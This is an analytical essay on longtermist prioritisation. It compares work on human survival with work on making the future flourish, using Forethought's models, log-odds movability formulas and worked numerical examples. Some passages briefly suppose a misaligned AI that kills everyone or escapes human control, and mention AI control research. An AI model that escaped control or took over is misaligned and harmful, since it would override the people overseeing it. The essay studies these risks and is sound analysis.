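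They may have disagreed less than it seems. MacAskill was thinking especially of the point at which it becomes certain that all Earth-originating intelligent life will disappear, and he put the chance of reaching that point this century at roughly 1% to 5%. Lock-in could be more likely than that without being very likely. Under the definition MacAskill later used, extinction can't be more likely than lock-in, because it removes nearly all the uncertainty about what happens next and so counts as a kind of lock-in.

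Comparing the probabilities of extinction and lock-in also may not settle much. The case for work on flourishing depends on a reasonable chance of lock-in if humanity survives, and on a large difference in value between the futures that people might lock in. Both conditions could hold even if extinction were more likely than lock-in overall.

In Forethought's essay, MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. If he is right, a good deal besides survival is at stake before 2100. But about two-thirds of the variance would remain after 2100, so his estimate also leaves a lot of room for deferring efforts to improve the future.

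MacAskill also argues that people who expect the effects of everything except extinction to fade over time can't easily justify trying to prevent an AI takeover. An AI that killed everyone would probably build its own civilisation. They can say this would be bad in the long run only if they predict that the AI's civilisation would be worse than ours, which is a judgement about the quality of the distant future. Forethought concludes that people who held this view consistently would try to make civilisation originating with humans more likely to survive, but would not prioritise alignment, because the AI's civilisation would also have originated with humans.

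The argument works against someone who thinks all such predictions are hopeless, but a sceptic could doubt only some of them. If Colbourn is right that the AI would have no consciousness and no human values, the choice is between a future with something of value in it and one with nothing of value. That seems easier to judge than whether American or Chinese dominance would be better in a million years. A sceptic could doubt that reforms of human institutions have predictable effects and still support work on alignment.

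### What can't wait

Much of what MacAskill recommends, including the self-guiding society he calls viatopia, is meant to keep deferral possible. According to *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, the main questions about how to reach viatopia include how widely power is distributed and when society should make its major decisions. People can answer both questions without knowing what the best future looks like.

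Forethought suggests that treaties on digital rights or space resources should expire unless governments renew them, and that countries could agree to a temporary ban on claiming resources beyond Earth. People who want to leave the big decisions to later generations have a strong reason to support these measures, because later generations can't decide what to do with the stars if somebody already owns them. It makes more sense to put off detailed plans for using distant galaxies well, as long as the galaxies are still available when the plans are ready.

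These measures could fail in the cases where they matter most. A government powerful enough to seize the solar system might also be powerful enough to ignore a ban on claiming it. Preventing anyone from becoming that powerful may therefore be more urgent than writing the rules.

### Surviving beyond this century

Deferring work on improving the future also requires humanity to survive long enough to complete it. A Forum user objected that MacAskill's S covers only this century, whereas longtermists care about existential security, which is much harder to achieve. Even if humanity is already likely to reach 2100, much more work on survival may remain than S suggests.

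MacAskill replied that later risk lowers the value of survival work and flourishing work equally. Let L be the chance of surviving the later centuries, given that humanity survives this one, which Forethought's SF model leaves out as a constant. With L put back, the value of the future is approximately

S × F × L

Suppose S is 0.8, F is 0.1 and L is 0.5, so the future is worth 0.04. Raising either S by a tenth, to 0.88, or F by a tenth, to 0.11, increases this to 0.044. If L were 0.05 instead, each change would add a tenth as much value, but they would still be equally good because L cancels when we compare them.

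L matters much more to whether either kind of work is worthwhile. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that, across a range of assumptions, pessimism about existential risk substantially reduces the value of mitigating it. Suppose, for example, that the risk is r in every century, and that the first century is worth 1, the second 2, the third 3, and so on. Removing all of this century's risk then gains 1 ÷ r, which is 100 if the risk is 1% but only 5 if it is 20%. Removing the larger risk does less good because the civilisation it saves will probably die soon anyway.

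Longtermists can avoid this conclusion if we live in a "time of perils", when risk is high but will soon become very low. If the risk in the example were 20% this century and 0.01% in each later one, removing this century's risk would gain 20 million instead of 5. Thorstad thinks this hypothesis is poorly supported, and Mogensen agrees that the case for longtermism arguably depends on it to a considerable extent.

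MacAskill is more optimistic, and quotes Carl Shulman's reasons for expecting risk to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Advanced technology could protect people from natural disasters and engineered diseases, for example, and AI could enforce treaties for billions of years. Shulman's argument holds even if this outcome is uncertain. A 50% chance of reaching a stable state that lasts a billion years gives civilisation an expected lifespan of at least 500 million years, even if it would otherwise end almost at once.

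If Thorstad is right, longtermists may have to give more weight to people alive today, but they wouldn't have a general reason to switch between survival work and flourishing work. The exception is when projects' benefits arrive at different times. A plan for using distant galaxies might achieve nothing for thousands of years, so high risk in the meantime would lower its expected value more than that of a project that also saves the next few centuries.

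L also does not cancel if one kind of work changes it. Suppose a survival project raises S from 0.80 to 0.82, an increase of 2.5%, and a flourishing project raises F from 0.100 to 0.102, an increase of 2%. The survival project is better. But if the flourishing project also raises L from 0.50 to 0.51, it increases the value of the future by about 4% and is better than the survival project.

MacAskill expects that anything which affects L will look more like flourishing work, such as helping people make wiser and more competent decisions. Another Forum user thought settling other planets would provide much more security. At a risk of 0.2% per year, he estimated that humanity would have to become about 1,000 times wiser to have an even chance of lasting 100,000 years, and he couldn't imagine what that would mean. The risk would have to fall by a factor of only about 290, but this doesn't undermine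 his point. If two settlements each faced that risk independently, and the survivors always rebuilt a lost settlement within a year, humanity would have a 67% chance of lasting that long. But a hostile superintelligence that destroyed one settlement would probably attack the other, so a second settlement does little to protect against the danger that worries Colbourn most.

Survival work can also raise S while lowering L. If a moratorium lasted until 2100 but nobody had solved alignment by then, humanity would still face the same danger in the next century. Suppose a moratorium raised S from 0.1 to 0.9 but lowered L from 0.9 to 0.5, because people might later break the agreement. The chance of surviving both this century and the later ones would rise from 9% to 45%, which is a fivefold increase, while S alone would rise ninefold. If researchers used the extra time to make alignment work,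 L would fall by less and the overall gain would be larger.

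## How far effort shifts each outcome, and which work then comes out ahead

Forethought's ratio of 36 compares removing the same share of each problem, and the three-world example compares gains of one percentage point. A donor can't buy either result directly. The effect of a year's work depends on how easily effort shifts each outcome, and an outcome's overall probability can be a poor guide to that.

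Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), by Fin Moorhouse and Carlo Leonardo Attubato, begins with a campaign for a bill in a city council. A campaigner might give the bill even odds because the members are undecided, or because most of them will follow the mayor, who has already taken a firm position that she doesn't know. Lobbying a few members could easily decide the vote in the first case, but would probably waste her money in the second. Moorhouse wrote the paper from an idea of Owen Cotton-Barratt's, and Attubato devised the model used to quantify it.

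### The hidden-difficulty model

Imagine replaying history from today many times, with differences at the start too small for anyone to notice. The share of replays in which an outcome happens is its objective chance, p. Attubato assumes that a unit of effort always shifts the log-odds of the outcome by the same amount, α, whatever its chance was to begin with:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(B + αE))

Here B is the log-odds if nobody makes any extra effort, and E is the amount of extra effort. The slope of this curve is the outcome's movability:

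α × p × (1 − p)

Effort shifts the chance of an outcome most when that chance is 50%, and very little when it is near 0% or 100%. If α is 0.1, a unit of effort raises a 50% chance by about 2.5 percentage points and a 1% chance by about 0.1 points.

Nobody knows p, so we have to average over the values it might have. The average of p(1 − p) is the average of p minus the average of p², and the average of p² is the square of the mean plus the variance. If m is the mean, then

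expected movability = α × [m(1 − m) − variance of p]

For a given mean m, uncertainty about p can therefore only reduce movability. If a person is sure that p is either 0 or 1, the variance equals m(1 − m) and effort achieves nothing.

In the three-world example, hopeless worlds have a probability of 0.5, middle worlds 0.3 and easy worlds 0.2. The mean chance of survival is 0.35. Someone who took that for the objective chance would calculate a movability of 0.35 × 0.65, or 0.2275, times α. But the variance is

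0.3 × 0.5² + 0.2 × 1² − 0.35² = 0.1525

which leaves only 0.075, a third as much. All of it comes from the middle worlds (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5), since no shift in log-odds can change a chance of exactly 0 or 1.

In the model, the chance of survival is also hard to raise in worlds that are nearly hopeless. Raising it from 1% to 2% takes about 18 times as large a shift in log-odds as raising it from 50% to 51%. The two increases might still be equally easy if, say, survival in the nearly hopeless world depended on a treaty that nobody had tried to negotiate. But then α would be much larger in that world, and the formula above would no longer hold, because Attubato derives it on the assumption that α doesn't depend on p.

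### How predetermined flourishing is

Moorhouse and Attubato define flourishing as reaching a mostly great future, one at least half as good as the best feasible future, given that humanity survives. This makes F a probability instead of an average value, and the value of the future is approximately the chance of surviving times the chance of then flourishing.

Moorhouse estimates how uncertain that second chance is by first asking what fraction of surviving civilisations at our stage of technology go on to flourish. He says he is wildly uncertain, so he starts from the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for someone who knows very little. It puts more weight near 0 and 1 than a flat distribution, which would express his uncertainty badly by making a chance between 45% and 55% a thousand times as plausible as one below 1 in 10,000. The Jeffreys prior has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.125,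 so it halves movability.

He then considers how civilisations might develop. If the value of a future is a product of many independent factors, few civilisations flourish, and nearly all the probability lies close to zero. But progress might also make further progress easier. Decent methods of inquiry expose bad assumptions, and institutions that work reasonably well build the trust people need to improve them. Any civilisation that started well enough might then drift towards flourishing, but nobody knows how common such a start is. We could represent that ignorance by spreading the probability evenly over log-odds. If the odds could be anything from 10,000 to 1 against to 10,000 to 1 in favour (invented bounds), expected movability is about 0.054α, compared with 0.25α for a chance known to be 50%.

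Moorhouse narrows the question to civilisations indistinguishable from ours. If the kind of civilisation settles the outcome, knowing which kind we live in should push the chance towards 0 or 1. But our world looks undecided. It isn't obviously heading for a rigid global government or a collapse of goodwill, and it isn't notably cautious and reflective. He thinks the second consideration is somewhat stronger. That may give too much weight to appearances, since a council can also look undecided to a lobbyist when all its members are waiting for the mayor.

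His final distribution puts most of the probability close to zero and perhaps 10% on chances between 0.1 and 0.95, with a small bump near 1. This uncertainty reduces the movability of flourishing by about 60% compared with knowing the chance for certain. The reduction is the same in an invented distribution where flourishing is impossible with probability 0.828, has an even chance with probability 0.144, and is guaranteed with probability 0.028. The mean is 0.1, and expected movability is 0.036α instead of 0.09α.

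John's argument that alignment is either easy or hopeless also counts against the work he prefers, improving the future. Our descendants might pursue or ignore the best futures whatever anyone does now. In Tremlett's symposium, John said he expected them to follow enlightened self-interest as they turned the stars into computers. The surer he is of that, the less he should expect present work to change it. But he also thought that present choices about AI governance could make a predictable difference to what they do. That implies a fair number of middle worlds, where flourishing is neither assured nor hopeless, and he would need to show that they exist, just as an alignment researcher would for alignment.

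### Whether survival is less predetermined

Uncertainty also reduces the movability of survival, but Moorhouse thinks it does so less than for flourishing, because people know more about survival. Near misses with nuclear weapons suggest that survival was never guaranteed. It is also easy to describe a path on which humanity survives, such as one where technology stays near its present level and advances only with caution. He concludes that survival work looks about twice as good relative to flourishing work as it did before accounting for uncertainty. For that to hold, survival must keep about 80% of its movability if flourishing keeps 40%.

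Moorhouse's figures depend on his judgement about the shape of distributions that nobody can observe. The near misses are evidence about nuclear war, but they have little bearing on whether alignment is hopeless, which is nearly the whole question for Colbourn or Yudkowsky. In the three-world example, survival loses 67% of its movability, slightly more than flourishing loses on Moorhouse's numbers, so anyone who believes in those worlds should adjust a little in favour of flourishing, the opposite of his conclusion.

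Moorhouse doesn't put much weight on the result either. He was struck by how small the penalties are, even for distributions that look almost completely predetermined, and he considers a factor of two in either direction minor. In the invented three-possibility distribution, flourishing would lose 90% of its movability only if the probability of the middle case fell from 14.4% to 3.6% while the mean stayed at 0.1.

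A commenter on the Forum version of the paper, *Is Flourishing Predetermined*, thought the real possibilities were more clustered than this. Humanity might stagnate, or keep about 10 billion people on Earth for a billion years. An AI civilisation might stay around the Sun, settle one galaxy, or settle many. The commenter estimated a gap of roughly 60 orders of magnitude between biological humans on Earth and the largest digital futures. A single threshold at half of the best feasible value leaves out every improvement below it. This may not matter much if value grows linearly with resources, because going from one galaxy to a million would add only 0.005% of the potential value of 20 billion galaxies. But if value has an upper limit, improvements below the threshold could account for most of what is at stake.

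St Jules argued in the symposium that extinction either happens or doesn't, whereas future agents' values lie on a continuum, so one person may have a better chance of slightly changing those values than of being the reason humanity survives. This would matter to somebody who ignores very small probabilities of making a difference, but it doesn't favour either kind of work in expected value unless the slight change is also worth more on average.

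### When uncertainty makes work look better

Moorhouse, posting as finm (2024), had made a similar argument in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* about problems that pay off only when fully solved, such as proving a theorem. If the difficulty could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude, any particular piece of extra work is unlikely to complete the solution. People who rely on a single best guess of the difficulty may think their work will make the difference when it probably won't. He recommended a "moderate fatalism", in which you expect not to make the difference but think the small chance justifies the effort.

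Cotton-Barratt replied that relying on a single best guess can also make people too pessimistic. If their best guess is that the problem will remain unsolved even with their help, then allowing for the possibility that the problem is easier makes the work look better. Moorhouse agreed.

For example, if a pessimist is certain that alignment has a 0.1% chance of success, its movability for her is about 0.001α. If she instead allows a 20% probability that the chance is really 50%, expected movability rises to about 0.051α, 50 times as much. This is consistent with the hidden-difficulty model because uncertainty reduces movability only when the mean stays the same, and her mean estimate has risen from 0.1% to about 10%.

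Cotton-Barratt's reply is therefore most useful to the people with the most extreme estimates. Colbourn is so pessimistic about alignment, and John about the default future, that admitting some doubt would probably raise the value of working on the problem, even if it also made the outcome look more predetermined.

### The proportional rule

The value of the future is approximately S × F. A small increase in S, written ΔS, adds F × ΔS, and a small increase in F adds S × ΔF. Flourishing work gains more when S × ΔF is larger than F × ΔS, or

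ΔF ÷ F > ΔS ÷ S

Flourishing work is better if it raises F by a larger percentage than survival work raises S. This is why, with MacAskill's numbers, raising F by one point was worth as much as raising S by eight points.

Now suppose that we know both chances and that a unit of effort shifts the log-odds of either by the same α. Survival work then raises S by a proportion α(1 − S), and flourishing work raises F by a proportion α(1 − F). The ratio of their values is

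(1 − F) ÷ (1 − S)

The table compares this with the ratio for complete solutions, using MacAskill's numbers, those of a pessimist about both survival and flourishing, and those from the toy model that John gave Colbourn.

| S | F | Ratio for one unit of effort on each | Ratio for complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 1.1 | 111 |

The two ratios differ by a factor of S ÷ F because the ratio for complete solutions also applies to removing 1% of each shortfall, which is much harder for flourishing when F is low. With MacAskill's numbers, removing 1% of each shortfall raises S from 80% to 80.2% and F from 10% to 10.9%, and the increase in F takes nearly eight times as large a shift in log-odds. In John's toy model, it raises F from 0.1% to about 1.1%, which is 11 times its original value.

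Nearly all of John's advantage therefore disappears if effort works on log-odds. The potential gain in his model is enormous, but a unit of effort barely moves a chance of 1 in 1,000, so the two effects almost cancel.

Even 1.1 may be too favorable to John's view. It comes from treating F as a 1 in 1,000 chance of the best future, whereas John described a default future that reliably produces a thousandth of the best value. If the default produces that much and there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of the best future, F is about 0.2%, but effort affects only the half that comes from the chance of the best future. Survival work would then be nearly twice as good as work to improve the future.

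With equal α and known chances, flourishing work is still more valuable whenever S is greater than F, which is also when flourishing is the bigger problem. Uncertainty can change which work comes out ahead. In the three-world example, with an F of 0.1 and Moorhouse's 60% reduction, a unit of effort raises F by 0.036α, or 0.36α as a proportion of F. The same effort raises survival by 0.075α, or 0.21α as a proportion of the 0.35 chance of survival. Flourishing work is therefore about 1.7 times as valuable as survival work.

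For the same worlds, the ratio was 12 when a point of F was as easy to gain as a point of survival in the middle worlds. On the log-odds scale, the effort that raises a 50% chance by one point raises F by only 0.14 points. The next table shows the recalculated results for the other versions of the example, with F still at 0.1.

| Hopeless | Middle | Easy | Ratio for equal percentage points | Ratio for equal shifts in log-odds |
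|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 12 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 12 | 1.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 5 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 25 | 3.6 |

Adding hopeless worlds in proportion still makes no difference. But survival work now comes out ahead when there are no easy worlds, so someone who thinks humanity won't survive by default, but could with effort, has a good case for putting survival first. That case doesn't rely on any special concern for people alive today.

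### If effort moves one outcome more than the other

Nothing guarantees that a unit of effort shifts both log-odds equally. If α differs between the two outcomes, the ratio with known chances becomes

(α for flourishing ÷ α for survival) × (1 − F) ÷ (1 − S)

With MacAskill's numbers, survival work wins if its α is more than 4.5 times that of work on improving the future. The threshold is only 1.1 times in John's toy model and 1.7 times in the starting version of the three-world example. If S and F are both 10%, the work with the larger α wins. Thomas Kwa estimates in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* that tractability spans about two to three orders of magnitude among the problems people spend time analysing. A difference well inside that range could reverse the result in every case.

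α already reflects how neglected a problem is, unlike tractability in the usual framework. The first few people in a field often find easy things to do, so α tends to fall as the field grows. Flourishing may have the larger α because so few people work on it, even if it is the harder problem.

Forethought guesses that flourishing's greater neglectedness cancels its lower tractability, which it measures by the share of the remaining problem that extra resources would solve. If so, a unit of effort removes the same share of either shortfall. At MacAskill's values, this requires flourishing to have an α eight times as large, and the ratio returns to 36. But Forethought gives a range of 10 to 100 for each factor. The ratio would fall to 3.6 if flourishing were 10 times more neglected and 100 times less tractable, and rise to 360 if it were 100 times more neglected and 10 times less tractable.

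Forethought gives some checkable reasons for doubting that work on flourishing is tractable. A single company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research, whereas rights for digital minds and rules for space require regulation, often by many countries at once. People may also oppose measures that go against their interests, such as welfare protections for AI systems that they want to use freely.

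Timing also weakens the case for working on questions about distant space now. They will arise late in the development of AI, when AI systems can do much of the work themselves, and early work may turn out to be irrelevant. Forethought thinks such projects can have very high expected value even after a 90% reduction. That may be true, but the same reduction would cut the ratio of 4.5 to 0.45, making survival work more than twice as good. New fields also take years to produce results, so this kind of work looks better if AGI is at least three years away.

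There are also reasons to think α for flourishing is large. Hardly anyone yet has a stake in who gets the distant galaxies, so a sensible proposal might meet little resistance. People can work on small present-day versions of later problems, as alignment researchers do when they study current models. Companies are already deciding what values to give their AI systems, and governments will soon have to decide who owns the resources on an asteroid, a decision that might set a precedent for star systems.

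Hardly any of these reasons apply to flourishing work as a whole. The value of α could differ more between a campaign for an asteroid treaty and a research programme on digital minds than between the average flourishing project and the average survival project. Moorhouse reaches a similar view and advises people to focus mainly on how promising particular projects are.

### Acting as if the other factor will go well

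The ratios above treat S and F as independent. Moorhouse, writing as finm, gave an example of how misleading that can be. Someone tosses a coin to choose between two puzzles and hides the chosen one in a box. One puzzle pays $1,000 but is practically impossible to solve in an hour (a chance below 0.1%), while the other is trivial and pays $1. Multiplying the average prize of $500.50 by the average chance of success, about 50%, suggests that an hour's work is worth about $250. (Moorhouse's dollar averages are ten times higher, which doesn't fit a prize of $1,000.) The hour is actually worth less than $1, because you almost certainly can't solve the valuable puzzle.

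Survival work could have the same problem. In Forethought's two equally likely states, F is 19% and the risk 2% if the world is well run, and F is 1% and the risk 38% if it is badly run. Applying the log-odds model to each state separately, survival work gains

0.5 × (0.19 × 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.62 × 0.38) ≈ 0.003

times α, and flourishing work gains

0.5 × (0.98 × 0.19 × 0.81 + 0.62 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.078

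times α. The ratio is about 26. If S and F had the same averages and spread but were independent, it would be about 5. If the correlation ran the other way, so that the riskier state had the F of 19%, the ratio would be only 2.3. How survival and flourishing are correlated can therefore matter more than the uncertainty about either of them.

Moorhouse and Attubato's rule of thumb from this is to act as though you are optimistic about the other factor. Someone choosing between survival projects should favour those that work best in worlds where humanity would go on to flourish. For example, one project might lower the risk by one percentage point in the well-run state, and another by five points in the badly run state. The first gains 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.19, or 0.00095, and the second gains 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.00025. The second project therefore does about a quarter as much good, even though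 it prevents five times as many catastrophes.

The economist Philip Trammell applied this reasoning to particular risks. If humans are violent by nature, nuclear war is more likely, and the future is probably worse even if they avoid it. Preventing nuclear war therefore disproportionately saves violent worlds, while deflecting an asteroid saves an average world. In the extreme case where violent futures contain more bad than good, preventing nuclear war does harm.

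One commenter replied that much of the danger comes from accidents, which aren't evidence that people are violent. Trammell accepted that this might leave little difference between preventing nuclear war and deflecting asteroids. Another commenter pointed out that behaviour varies between people and depends on circumstances, so that somebody would have started a war is weak evidence of how humans will behave in the long run. These objections weaken the correlation for nuclear war, but they have less force for a catastrophe caused by governments that can't cooperate, if the same governments would go on to divide up the stars.

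Someone can be optimistic in this way without believing that things will go well. In a world where F is zero, no survival project adds any value, so a person choosing between survival projects can ignore that world, just as the student choosing between algebra and geometry can ignore the chance that the exam is cancelled. Worlds where F is low but positive still count, but they get correspondingly little weight.

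In a comment on the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt explained that if a problem has probability p of being solvable, work on it is worth p times what it would be worth if the problem were certainly solvable. Comparing a survival project with anything else also requires this multiplication, and the lost-worlds argument goes wrong when people skip it.

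The rule can also help people choose which projects to combine. One commenter on Trammell's post noted that in middle worlds, careless developers would build a misaligned AI unless somebody influenced them. The commenter concluded that alignment research becomes more valuable alongside efforts to spread a safety mindset and build coalitions of safety-minded research teams, because a solution helps only if the leading developers use it.

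### What people would do differently

Symposium participant Lizka asked what anyone would change about their work after deciding that improving the future mattered more than preventing extinction, or the reverse. Another participant, OscarD, found it surprisingly hard to think of important examples of such changes. Making the transition to superintelligence wiser and more cautious would reduce the risk of extinction and also make human takeovers and the suffering of digital minds less likely. He wondered whether so much overlap was suspicious.

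It would be suspicious if the best project for one aim were also the best for the other. Forethought points out that when two quantities are imperfectly correlated and there are many options, the option that maximises one of them is very unlikely to maximise their product. But a project can be the best overall without being the best for either aim, because small proportional gains add:

proportional gain in value ≈ ΔS ÷ S + ΔF ÷ F

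With S at 80% and F at 10%, suppose that a specialised survival project raises S by one point, a gain of 1.25%, and a specialised flourishing project raises F by 0.2 points, a gain of 2%. A project that did half as well as each specialist would gain about 1.6%, less than the flourishing project. One that did 70% as well as each would gain about 2.3% and beat them both. (These projects are invented.)

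OscarD thought that helping companies and governments, especially the US government, understand the relevant issues served both aims. Choosing what values to align AI with may also serve both. Forethought would like a target that leads to a good future even if the AI escapes human control, and that guides society towards viatopia if it doesn't. Such a target would improve some of the worlds where alignment fails as well as those where it succeeds.

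Other work mostly serves one aim. OscarD expected AI control, which tries to get useful work from AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, to look especially promising to people focused on preventing extinction. To people focused on the quality of the future, research on the sentience and rights of digital minds looks better, and protection against asteroids and supervolcanoes looks worse.

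Biosecurity is harder to classify. OscarD thought that a pandemic was very unlikely to cause extinction without AI. If so, the long-term value of preventing one depends mostly on how a lesser disaster would affect F. It might bring down liberal democracies, or it might scare the world into cooperating more, and he guessed that these effects roughly balance. People who work on pandemics to save lives now don't need to settle this question first.

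The two aims can also conflict. In the world-government example, which Forethought's *Against Maxipok* also uses, removing a small risk of extinction does more harm than good. A strict moratorium could create the same conflict if enforcing it gave a government powers that it never gave up. At Colbourn's level of risk, this harm would rarely outweigh the gain in survival. Raising the chance of survival from 10% to 20% doubles the expected value of the future for a given F, so it would still be worthwhile if it cut F by less than half.

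### The case for doing both

A ratio above 1 shows where the next unit of effort should go, but not that everyone should move there. The Global Priorities Project piece models a problem that is solved once total resources pass an unknown threshold. If the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale between two limits, each doubling of resources adds the same chance of success, so the value of one more unit is inversely proportional to the resources already spent. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt restates this result, that expected benefits should often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested, and then turns from single problems to whole fields.

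Suppose 1,000 people work on survival and 10 on flourishing, and that if the two fields were equal in size, one more person on survival would do three times as much good as one more on flourishing. With logarithmic returns, the best division is three to one, or about 757 people on survival and 253 on flourishing. The next person to join would therefore do about 33 times as much good by working on flourishing, even though most people should work on survival. This advantage would shrink as people moved from survival to flourishing, and disappear when the ratio reached three to one.

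This pattern holds only between the two limits. Below the lower one, the field has too few people to have any chance of solving the problem. A field of ten people working on the long-term future of civilisation may well be below that limit. If so, an eleventh person would achieve little directly and would be useful mainly for helping the field grow large enough to matter. Forethought thinks AI safety grew in much this way. It believes the most important task in the area for now is to make work on flourishing more tractable, through basic research and new organisations.

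Forethought expects personal fit to settle many career choices, because the best portfolio includes much of both kinds of work. Flourishing work suits generalists who can tolerate a field with few agreed methods and who take unusual ethical ideas seriously. Many other people would do more good in established areas such as AI safety and biosecurity, or by building skills and savings until there is more flourishing work for them to do.
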